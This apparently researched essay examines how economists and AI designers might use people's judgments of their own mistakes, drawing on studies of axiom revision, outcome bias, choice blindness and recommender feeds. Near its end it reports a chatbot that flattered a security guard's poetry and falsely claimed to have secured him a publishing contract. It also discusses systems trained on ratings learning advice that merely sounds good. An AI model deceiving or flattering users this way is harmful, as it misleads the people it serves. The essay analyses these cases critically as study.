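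Independence is the rule closest to the one Savage broke, and people changed their choices in only a third of the conflicts with it. It is more puzzling that people who broke dominance left the conflict in place about half the time, since 90% of participants accepted that axiom, more than any other. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that the three rules people were least likely to act on all involve combining probabilities. Their data cannot show whether participants disagreed with how these rules applied or failed to see why their choices broke them.

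### The choices people leave in conflict

People left 37% of the conflicts alone. In these cases, they judged that they wanted both to follow the rule and to keep the choice that broke it, so a method that uses a person's own judgments needs a way to handle them.

Tiredness explains some of these cases. People faced about six conflicts on average, and some faced as many as 22. They left 31% of conflicts alone the first time a given rule led to one and 40% the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, people had to pay a dollar to make a choice themselves instead of letting the rule do it. They accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts, and the share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%.

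Other people may have meant to keep both the rule and the choice that broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite the economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, who argue that someone can reasonably prefer a rule in general and an exception in a particular case. The smoker might have a rule against smoking after dinner and still think she was right to smoke on the night of her father's funeral. If the designer insists on consistency, he will count either the rule or the cigarette as a mistake, even though she regrets neither.

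Dietrich and colleagues quote a test proposed by Gilboa, under which behaviour is rational for someone if she does not wish to change it when she sees an analysis of it. By this test, a person who leaves a conflict unresolved has made no mistake. But the test does not distinguish someone who has thought carefully from someone who is tired and wants to leave, and the experiment on fatigue suggests that a designer would meet both.

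### How the conflict is shown

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only independence, its opposite and a few other rules. They simplified the screen: they asked people whether they wanted to keep the rule, and whether they wanted their original gambles or the ones that followed from the rule. The earlier screen had left people's answers in place unless they acted.

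| Rule accepted and broken | Setting | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence | Online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence | Laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Opposite of independence | Online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Online, people changed their choices to fit the opposite rule as readily as to fit independence. A quarter of them had initially accepted the opposite rule, compared with 14% in the laboratory. Those who did worse on questions about how the experiment worked were more likely to accept the opposite rule. An observer who saw only the revisions could not tell whether a rule was a person's considered principle or one she had misunderstood. Even in the laboratory, the difference between independence and its opposite was small enough to be due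 to chance. The clear contrast came from combining the results for all six rules.

The experiment included a test of cognitive reflection, made up of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who scored below average on it changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%, so they were about evenly split on whether their choices or the rule was the mistake. People who dropped the rule took longer to make their first click, 41 seconds against 28 for those who changed their choices.

 

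One participant wrote that she switched quickly because the gambles that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". Such a person may be using the rule to settle a choice she found hard, rather than to correct a mistake.

Nielsen and Rehbeck compare their procedure with several others that differ in what the person sees. Some experimenters show people their earlier choices and let them choose again, without mentioning any rule. This puts no pressure on people, but if an answer changes, there is no way to tell which answer was the mistake. Slovic and Tversky gave people a reason to change, but the reason came from the experimenters. Nielsen and Rehbeck used a rule that people had already accepted in the abstract, before they knew which gambles it would apply to. They might not have accepted it if they had seen those gambles first.

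In both the laboratory study and the version with the one-dollar charge, people who had accepted an axiom and settled a conflict usually kept the axiom. It is unknown how stable an individual's verdict is, because each participant judged each conflict only once, within a session of about an hour. The smoker might call last night's cigarette a mistake if an assistant reminds her of her rule, but defend it if the assistant reminds her how much she enjoyed the evening. An assistant that records her verdict should also record what it had just shown her.

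### Using revised choices to give advice

Because economists give advice, they want to separate people's preferences from their mistakes. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They presented the same decision in different ways, explained any inconsistencies in the answers, and let the students reconsider. On average, the reconsidered choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms of expected utility theory.

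The exception concerned regret. Another version of the abstract by Benjamin and colleagues describes it as a counterfactual reference point, meaning a comparison with what might have happened. The same comparison influenced the healthy participants in Camille and Coricelli's gambling experiments. Standard theory treats it as irrelevant, because money a person did not win cannot add to the money she has. If people still care about it after reconsidering, the revisions alone cannot show whether they have failed to correct a mistake or the theory has left out something they value.

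The practical use is in choosing investments. Kimball (2020), in *Dan Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball*, a blog post about the paper, explains that financial advisers usually measure how a client's attitude to risk ranks against other people's, whereas economic theory requires a number. A textbook formula shows why the number matters. The share of savings to put in shares is the extra return expected from them, divided by the variance of that return times the client's risk aversion. Suppose the extra return is 6% a year and the variance is 0.04. A client with a risk aversion of 5 should then put 30% of her savings in shares, and one with a risk aversion of 3 should put in 50%. If her first answers imply 5 and her reconsidered answers imply 3, the adviser has to decide which set of answers to believe before he can advise her at all. (The figures are invented, and the change could go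 in either direction.)

Benjamin and his co-authors would trust the reconsidered answers. So would Nielsen and Rehbeck, who argue that a person revising her choices has strictly more information than when she first made them. Trusting the revised answers is a normative assumption, though a mild one. It is weakest when the extra information comes with pressure, tiredness or a rule the person has misunderstood.

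### The inner rational agent

Economists have traditionally inferred people's preferences from their choices. In a Caltech article, Nielsen says it sounds crazy to tell someone who picked apples that she really prefers oranges, but argues that if some choices are mistakes, economists also have to consider which principles people like.

Behavioural welfare economics tries to separate people's values from their biases to guide public policy. Its best-known advocates, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, defend nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear, without forbidding any. Nudges aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". According to Dietrich and colleagues, analysts try to work out a person's latent preferences, the ones she would show if she had full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. In Armstrong and Mindermann's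 terms, these latent preferences are the reward function, and lapses of attention and self-control belong to the planner.

Breaking an axiom is weak evidence about latent preferences, because it shows that something is inconsistent without showing what to correct. Suppose the smoker would rather smoke than chew nicotine gum, would rather chew gum than have nothing, and would rather have nothing than smoke. Her preferences run in a circle, and reversing any one of them breaks it:

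| Preference the analyst reverses | Corrected order, best first |
|---|---|
| Smoking over gum | Gum, nothing, smoking |
| Gum over nothing | Nothing, smoking, gum |
| Nothing over smoking | Smoking, gum, nothing |

Each correction gives her a different favourite. Dietrich and colleagues make the same point with an abstract example. The axiom does not show which of the three preferences is mistaken, so they conclude that the analyst must find the specific error in her thinking that produced one of them.

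Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, raise a deeper objection. They call the search for latent preferences "preference purification", and argue that it assumes each person has an inner rational agent with coherent preferences, whose choices the person's psychology distorts. They find this assumption psychologically implausible. Suppose the smoker wants a cigarette only when there is an ashtray on the table. An economist might treat the ashtray as an irrelevant influence and try to work out what she wants without it. But an ashtray could make her want to smoke even if she had full attention, perfect information and complete self-control, so removing every error may still leave her with preferences that depend on whether an ashtray is there.

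The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and his co-authors by separating three criticisms and questioning all of them. The criticisms are that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that economists have little evidence about what anyone's purified preferences are, and that policy should help people choose instead of trying to satisfy purified preferences on their behalf. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) clarified what they meant by behavioural welfare economics and acknowledged that Hausman did not fully endorse the approach they were criticising.

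The experiments bear mainly on the question of evidence. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not have to assume that their participants had coherent underlying preferences, because they asked them which side of each conflict to give up. In 47% of conflicts, participants gave the kind of answer that behavioural economists want, but they did so by reasoning about their own choices. Dietrich and colleagues make a similar distinction about Savage. They accept that he coherently corrected an error by looking at the tickets in a new way, not by deducing his choice from a requirement of rationality. They deny that his example shows that economists can identify and counteract errors for people who have not reasoned in this way.

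Both proposals for AI systems face a version of this objection. Ku's search for a coherent decision algorithm comes close to looking for an inner rational agent, although Ku's other requirements allow for mistakes. Armstrong does not need an inner agent, because his synthesis openly constructs a utility function. But he still has to answer the criticism that a system should help the smoker choose rather than act on a tidied version of her wishes.

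### Feeds that follow stated preferences

Social media companies make a related decision on a large scale when they rank posts. Most rank them by engagement, such as clicks and replies, and so treat what people do as a guide to what they want. They could instead ask users what they would like to see.

In a preregistered study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared posts selected by Twitter's engagement ranking with posts in reverse chronological order. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked. The researchers also explored ranking posts by users' stated preferences, which reduced angry, partisan and hostile content but might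 show users more posts that agreed with their existing views.

That drawback shows the limits of asking about one item at a time. A user may sincerely prefer each agreeable post to each disagreeable one and also wish not to live in an echo chamber. A ranking based on hundreds of her judgments of single posts would leave out her opinion of the resulting feed, which is a meta-preference.

Milli and colleagues favour a balance between engagement and stated preferences, but the resulting ranking depends on how the two are weighted. Suppose an angry post has a 30% chance of a click and the user rates it −0.5, while a calm post has a 10% chance of a click and a rating of 0.5. If ratings have weight w and clicks have weight 1 − w, the angry post scores 0.3 − 0.8w and the calm one scores 0.1 + 0.4w, so the calm post ranks higher once w is above one-sixth. In this invented case a small weight on ratings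 is enough to change what the user sees, but the threshold would move if the designer measured ratings on a different scale. Armstrong's synthesis has the same difficulty when it puts preferences on a common scale.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built systems that made personalised recommendations in real time, based on either a person's actual preferences or her ideal ones, meaning what she would ideally like to want. Their experiment, also registered in advance, had 6,488 participants. Recommendations based on ideal preferences received somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who got them felt better off and felt more strongly that their time had been well spent.

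Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing an assistant that sides with a person's higher-order wishes. Its result could have gone the other way, since people might have found their ideal recommendations dull or felt nagged by the system. But the experiment measured success by people's own judgments. It shows that people approve of a system that follows their ideals, which a critic who thinks those ideals are mostly borrowed from respectable opinion would also expect. Watson's man with the aversion to divorce, for example, might report that a feed praising marriage was time well spent.

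### Feedback after the consequences

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. People usually rate an answer before anyone has acted on it, so a system can learn to give advice that sounds good but turns out badly. For example, an adviser who tells a smoker that a certain nicotine patch suits everyone may get a better rating at first than one who mentions that the patch can cause a rash.

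*RLHS* (2025) describes a method for training an AI system on ratings that people give after they see a simulation of what happens when someone follows its advice. The researchers compared this with training on immediate feedback in three tasks in which the AI acts as a consultant, and they also ran experiments with people. Training on the later ratings gave users significantly better results and kept their satisfaction high. The researchers found some evidence that the improvement carried over between tasks. They note that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of decisions that unfold in many stages, which would include most attempts to give up smoking.

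People who judge a choice by its outcome can mistake bad luck for a bad decision. If the smoker saw only a simulation in which the nicotine patch gave her a rash, she would give good advice a low rating. Showing her many simulations can correct for luck, which a single regret can't do. The patch would work in nine out of ten of them, and her average rating would be close to the true value of the choice, provided the simulator had the odds right.

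The correction depends on ratings that record how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose a different patch also helps nine users in ten, which she scores at 1, but puts the tenth in hospital, which she scores at −20. Its expected score is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so she would do better without it. If she could only approve or disapprove of each simulated outcome, the patch would get 90% approval and the system would learn to recommend it.

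Hindsight also gives whoever writes the simulation more influence over the person's judgment. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals are meant to avoid long descriptions, and a simulated future is one. Two accurate simulations would lead a smoker to judge last night's cigarette differently if one dwelt on her cough and the other on the conversation she had while smoking.

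## How judgments about one's own mistakes go wrong

A method that relies on a person's judgments of her mistakes can fail because she calls good choices mistakes or overlooks bad ones. It can also fail when she applies her standards correctly but learned them from people who were wrong. Psychologists can study errors about particular choices in experiments where the researcher knows something the participant does not. Errors about standards are harder to study because nobody has a similar advantage in knowing which standards are right.

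### Judging a decision by its result

If the smoker regrets the nicotine patch because it gave her a rash, she is blaming a sound decision for bad luck. Baron and Hershey tested whether people make this mistake when they judge someone else's decisions, in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In one of their stories, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. He chooses the operation. In one version it succeeds, and in another he dies. Twenty students rated the thinking behind this and similar medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). On average, they rated the same decision 0.70 points higher when it had turned out well.

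A bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision if the decision-maker may have known something that the judge does not. It can also teach people the odds for next time. To rule out both, Baron and Hershey ran a later experiment with 40 people, using gambles in which a fair roulette wheel decided the result and everyone knew the odds. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and he learned the gamble's result whichever he chose. The table gives the average ratings of his thinking, on a scale from −30 to 30.

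| What he chose | How the gamble came out | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | He would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| The certain $200 | He would have won nothing | 15.1 |

The last two rows describe the same decision with the same payment, and differ only in how the rejected gamble turned out. In Camille and colleagues' study, healthy people felt worse after seeing that the other wheel had paid more. In the experiment in the table, the same comparison also lowered people's opinion of the man's reasoning.

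Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass story online with 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed.

The two studies got different answers on whether people consider this an error. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether the outcome should affect such ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, so the students had rated badly by their own standards. In the replication, only 44 people said that outcomes should probably or definitely not count, and the average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant outcomes should count. Aiyer and colleagues asked this afterwards, so some people may have been defending the rating they had just given. But if most people sincerely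 think that outcomes should count, a designer who corrects their verdicts for outcome bias is overruling their own view of how to judge a decision.

People who reject the influence of outcomes are still affected by it. The 44 rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Four of Baron and Hershey's eight students said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. This is a very small sample, but it fits Armstrong and Mindermann's warning that people have blind spots about their own biases. The smoker's assurance that she has allowed for bad luck is therefore weak evidence that she has.

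None of these participants judged their own decisions. Aiyer and colleagues describe the original study as covering people's own decisions too, but its stories were about physicians, patients and a man choosing a prize. The bias could be weaker when people judge themselves. The smoker, for example, remembers what she knew when she put on the patch and does not have to guess it from the rash. But the bias could also be stronger, because she suffered the rash herself.

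### Hindsight and second thoughts

An observer can try to separate bad luck from bad decisions by asking a smoker whether she would make the same choice again knowing only what she knew then. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, a news report on a journal study, gives a reason to doubt her answer. Pilots rated past decisions as better and less risky when the results had been good, and said they were more likely to make the same choice. Experienced pilots did this as much as novices.

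The question also relies on memory. Baron and Hershey describe an experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which people learned how an episode had ended, then estimated how likely they would have thought that ending without knowing it. Their estimates were higher than those of people who did not know the ending. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) explain that people selectively recall information that fits what they now know and mistake how easily they can understand an outcome for how likely it was beforehand.

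For many decisions, such a shift would not change the verdict. The smoker scored a successful patch at 1 and a rash at −1, with a 10% risk of a rash, so the patch would look like a bad choice only if she misremembered the risk as more than 50%. If the rash were serious enough to score −8, the patch would still have been worth using, at 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. But if she remembered the risk as 12%, the score would be 0.88 − 0.96 = −0.08, and she would judge a sound decision to be a mistake. Hindsight is most likely to cause this error when the original decision was close.

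Regret also depends on whether a person did something or left things as they were. Aiyer and colleagues cite earlier work, going back to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1982, in which people regretted a failure more when it came from acting than from not acting. If the smoker tries a new patch and gets a rash, she may regret her choice more than a friend who gets the same rash from staying with her old patch. An assistant that learned from both women's regrets would favour leaving things alone, even though both choices led to the same rash.

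The difference does not always hold. *Regret in repeat purchase versus switching decisions* (Inman and Zeelenberg, 2002) studies shoppers who either buy the same product again or switch, and argues that people feel less regret over a decision they can justify. The smoker would then regret her new patch less if the old one had stopped working. Her regret would still be evidence of how good her decision was, but partly because it measures how good a reason she can give for it, which depends on her skill at giving reasons.

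Being able to undo a choice can also make people less satisfied with it. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, let some photography students change their minds about which of their prints to keep. Those students liked their prints less than students who could not change their minds. Students had not expected the option to affect how much they liked their prints, and most wanted to have it. An assistant that asks the smoker every week whether she wants to reconsider her choices might therefore make her less happy with good choices, then record her unhappiness as evidence that they were mistakes.

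### Mistakes that people miss or do not mention

People also overlook choices they would reject if they saw them clearly. Wells and Iyengar (2005), in *Positive Illusions of Preference Consistency*, note that people who act against an attitude they have stated tend to change the attitude to match what they did. After enough cigarettes, the smoker may decide that smoking was never so bad, and she would then list fewer mistakes even though her behaviour had not changed.

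Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the cards, handed participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed 13% of the 354 swaps. Even counting what they said afterwards, they detected at most 26%.

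Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Participants were as confident, detailed and emotional when explaining choices they had not made as when explaining choices they had. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, which could not have been reasons for their original choice. If the smoker can explain a choice she never made, her fluent explanation of last night's cigarette is poor evidence that she endorses having smoked it.

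Other laboratories have found that people miss many of the swaps, but how many varies. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* tested participants in Singapore on a computer, and they noticed 16.9% of the swaps at the time. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones.

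It is less clear whether people notice more swaps when they care about the choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found almost no difference among 87 adolescents, who noticed 11.1% of swaps at the time when the choice was highly relevant to them and 9.5% when it was not. But other experiments found that children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar chocolate brands, and that people caught nearly every change to their answers about their own rule-breaking, such as cheating in an exam. The smoker is unlikely to forget that she smokes, so the danger is greatest with small choices, such as what she agreed to buy or watch.

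Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They suspected that many participants notice the swap but don't mention it. They tested 64 people on a computer, swapping 8 of 30 choices, and measured pupil size, which increases with surprise. Afterwards they revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs.

| Pictures | People | Swaps reported at the time | Unreported swaps picked out later |
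|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | 41 | 56% | 83% |
| Faces in black and white | 23 | 60% | 29% |

Participants' pupils widened after swaps, including swaps they did not report. Many who said nothing thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swap was part of the experiment. Most of the participants who saw colour photographs and never reported a swap admitted giving reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen.

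The dispute is partly about method. In response to the suggestion that participants were afraid to speak up, Johansson said that interviews after the original experiment had confirmed that the effect was real, the British Psychological Society reported. People may also be more or less reluctant to complain to a computer than to a person holding a card. In Grassi and colleagues' experiments, participants' later answers depended on memory, and their memory for the faces was poor. They later picked out only about half of the swaps they had reported at the time, so the 29% in the table probably understates how many unreported swaps they had noticed. An earlier pupil study found the same widening but attributed it to mental effort in people unaware of the swap.

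A designer needs a different remedy for each explanation. If the smoker doesn't notice that an outcome isn't what she chose, asking about her feelings won't reveal the error, but comparing the outcome with a record of her original choice will. If she notices but says nothing, she has made a self-judgment, and the observer might learn of it by making it easier for her to complain.

### Standards learned from other people

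In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. His town has taught him that this is theft and a sin, and he believes it. He writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him. Then he remembers how kind Jim has been to him, tears up the letter and decides that he will go to hell.

Huck knows what he did and applies his standard correctly. By that standard, tearing up the letter was wrong, but almost every reader thinks it was the best thing he does in the book. An assistant that trusted his judgment of himself would help him rewrite the letter.

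The regret rule does little better. Earlier in the novel, Huck lies to protect Jim from men who are hunting runaway slaves, and feels bad because he thinks he has done wrong. Then he realises that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. He would regret either choice, as in the imagined "hyperregret disorder", but for the ordinary reason that his conscience conflicts with his friendship.

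Philosophers disagree about what moves Huck. Some think he acts from sympathy, which happened to lead him to do the right thing. Others think he is responding to a good reason he could not state, which is that Jim is a person like himself. If the second group is right, Huck's action expresses one of his values better than his judgment does. Watson's appeal to what a person judges in a cool and honest moment does not solve this problem, because Huck thinks the matter over sincerely and still concludes that he is wicked.

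Armstrong's synthesis could protect Jim only if Huck's friendship outweighs his conscience. If one of Huck's own criteria is "do what respectable people say is right", and nothing in him overrules it, Ku's procedure would extrapolate towards sending the letter that turns Jim in.

In a less dramatic case, a man's church taught him that dancing is shameful. He dances at his niece's wedding, enjoys it and harms nobody, then lies awake wishing he had stayed in his seat and had no desire to dance. His self-judgments resemble the smoker's in every respect that the proposals measure. He regrets the act, disowns the desire and may have a policy against it. Unlike the smoker's cigarettes, dancing does not harm him. An observer who dismisses his shame for that reason is relying on a view of what harms people, either the observer's own or the man's, if he has one.

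### What information and freedom from manipulation repair

A designer might accept self-judgments only if people make them under better conditions. Lewis's condition of full acquaintance would correct errors caused by a missing fact. For example, someone who has defended a photograph they did not choose only needs to see a recording of the choice to notice the error.

Requiring full information does not correct outcome bias in the same way, because the result of a decision is also information. Learning about the rash gives the smoker more information but makes her a worse judge of her decision. She should judge whether she decided well using only what she could have known at the time, but she should use all the information to judge whether the patch is worth wanting. "Full information" is not a definite rule until someone specifies which question she is answering.

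Full information helps Huck only if his moral beliefs respond to facts. Proof that there is no hell would remove one of his fears but not his belief that helping Jim is stealing. Imagining Jim's life in slavery might change his mind, but many slave-owners saw that life every day and kept their standards. The full-information rule therefore assumes that a person already has some concern, such as sympathy, that the facts can affect, and that this concern is strong enough to outweigh the standard she has learned.

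Another rule would discard judgments that result from manipulation, but applying it requires an account of which influences are legitimate. The rule seems to give the right answer about Huck, whose town has a motive for teaching children that runaways are stolen property. But Huck has also spent weeks on a raft with Jim, who has been kind to him and needs his help, and a slave-owner could call that manipulation. To favour Huck's sympathy, the account has to treat friendship as a more legitimate influence than Sunday school.

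A designer could leave that decision to the person by explaining how they came to hold a standard and asking whether they still accept it. Suppose the man who is ashamed of dancing learns that his church banned it because a minister had quarrelled with the owner of the dance hall. He might drop the standard. But if he also learned that he is honest because his father beat him for lying, he would probably disapprove of the beatings and go on valuing honesty. A standard's bad origin does not show that the standard is bad, so he has to assess it by his other standards, and the regress about authority begins again.

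These rules may still be worth using. They would remove many judgments that nearly everyone agrees are errors, such as a sincere regret based on a false belief about cancer. They also make the designer's assumptions easier to see. But when a whole community has taught a person what to be ashamed of, both rules depend on a judgment about what she should have learned.

### How many of the choices people flag are mistakes

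Even someone who judges her own mistakes fairly reliably can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of the smoker's choices are mistakes, and that she flags 70% of the mistakes and 20% of the other choices. Out of 1,000 choices, she flags 70 of the 100 mistakes and 180 of the 900 good choices. Only 70 of her 250 flags, or 28%, mark real mistakes, because good choices are so much more common than mistakes.

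The flags are still useful. A choice she flags is nearly three times as likely to be a mistake as one picked at random, and only 30 of the 750 choices she doesn't flag, or 4%, are mistakes. An assistant could reasonably ask her more about a choice because she flagged it, but one flag wouldn't justify preventing every choice of that kind.

Asking her again helps only if her errors vary from one time to the next. The table compares two possibilities. In the middle column, her answers are independent and have the same error rates each time. In the last column, half of her 180 false alarms concern good choices that turned out badly, and she judges them to be mistakes every time. The other half are random.

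| Times asked, with "mistake" as the answer every time | Share that are mistakes, if errors vary | Share that are mistakes, if half of the false alarms persist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 58% | 33% |
| 3 | 83% | 27% |

In the last column, the third question makes the result worse. The 90 unlucky choices remain on the list, while some real mistakes drop off each time because she happens to excuse them. Outcome bias and learned shame are likely to persist in this way, so a designer who keeps only her most consistent regrets could end up with a list of choices that turned out badly by chance or that she was raised to be ashamed of.

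All of these calculations require knowing which choices were mistakes without relying on the judgments being tested. The researchers knew this in the experiments because Johansson and colleagues had seen which face each person pointed at, and Baron and Hershey had written the odds into the stories. Nobody has such a record of the smoker's evenings, and the rates of 70% and 20% would depend on who supplied the record.

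Suppose 100 of her 250 flags concern cigarettes. A doctor counts all 100 cigarettes as mistakes, while a friend counts only the 40 that broke a plan she had made. Both agree that 30 of her other 150 flags mark mistakes. From the same flags and the same behavior, the doctor concludes that 130 flags are right, or 52%, and the friend concludes that 70 are, or 28%.

Keys and Schwartz (2007) argue that formal rules of rational choice are not a good enough outside standard, because the psychological processes that make a choice look irrational can also affect how the person experiences the result. Suppose the smoker books the more expensive of two hotels because the website first showed her a third that cost even more. If that comparison also makes her whole stay feel like a bargain, she may enjoy it more than she would have enjoyed the cheaper hotel, so it is not obvious that she chose badly.

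A person's careful judgments could also serve as the standard for her quick ones. This is practical, and the revision experiments did something similar. But this only measures how often the two agree. If outcome bias or shame affects both, the shared error will count as a success.

### When an AI system collects the judgments

A system that asks people about their mistakes may change what they count as a mistake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change with time and context. It concludes that a general assistant should follow standards for what a good assistant does, negotiated by the people it affects, rather than simply take a user's preferences as its target. Such standards could forbid an assistant from steering its user's opinion of herself,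 but the negotiators would have been shaped by their own upbringing, as Huck was.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet an agent. He prepared carefully for the meeting, but there was no contract and no agent. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office to ask for an explanation.

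If someone had asked the guard before the meeting whether he endorsed the time he was spending on this, he would probably have said yes. Requiring that judgments be free from manipulation would exclude that answer, since he was relying on false statements. Ji's other example is harder because it involves no deception. A student chooses computer science when AI makes the degree look valuable, while the same technology is changing the jobs the degree leads to. Ji argues that AI systems, by ranking paths and presenting some futures as realistic, can influence which goals people form. If so, the student's later approval of the choice would come partly from the system that recommended it.

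Ji's evidence consists of cases and philosophical argument, so it does not measure how often this happens or how long the effects last. Measuring them would require comparing users with people who had not talked to the system, because preferences change anyway. *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, an online post, describes an experiment on manipulated choices in which 62% of the people who saw the options in an order meant to favour the worse one changed their preference. In the control group, 41% changed theirs within two weeks. Without the control group, a reader would have blamed the manipulation for all of the changes, when it may have caused only about a third of them.

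An assistant that keeps a record of a person's past judgments can present her with a judgment she never made, as the experimenter with the cards did. Suppose the smoker told it in March that she wanted to smoke only at weekends, but its summary wrongly records that she wanted to quit. In June it reminds her that she wanted to quit and asks how she feels about last night's cigarette. She may correct it. She may also notice the error and let it pass, as many of Grassi and colleagues' participants did, or accept it and explain why quitting mattered to her.

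In the Singapore experiment, people's preferences moved towards the choices they were led to believe they had made, and the change lasted for minutes but not for days or weeks. The assistant could ask for a judgment and store it within those minutes. The smoker might return to her earlier opinion by the next morning, but the assistant would still have a record that she considered every weekday and weekend cigarette a mistake.

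A designer could reduce this risk by keeping the smoker's original words and asking for a fresh judgment before showing her an old one. He could also use one system to collect her judgments and another to act on them, so that the collector gains nothing from answers that make its work easier. These precautions would reduce the influence, but the collector would still choose when to ask. If it asks the smoker about her cigarette the next morning, she is more likely to express regret than if it asks while she is smoking.
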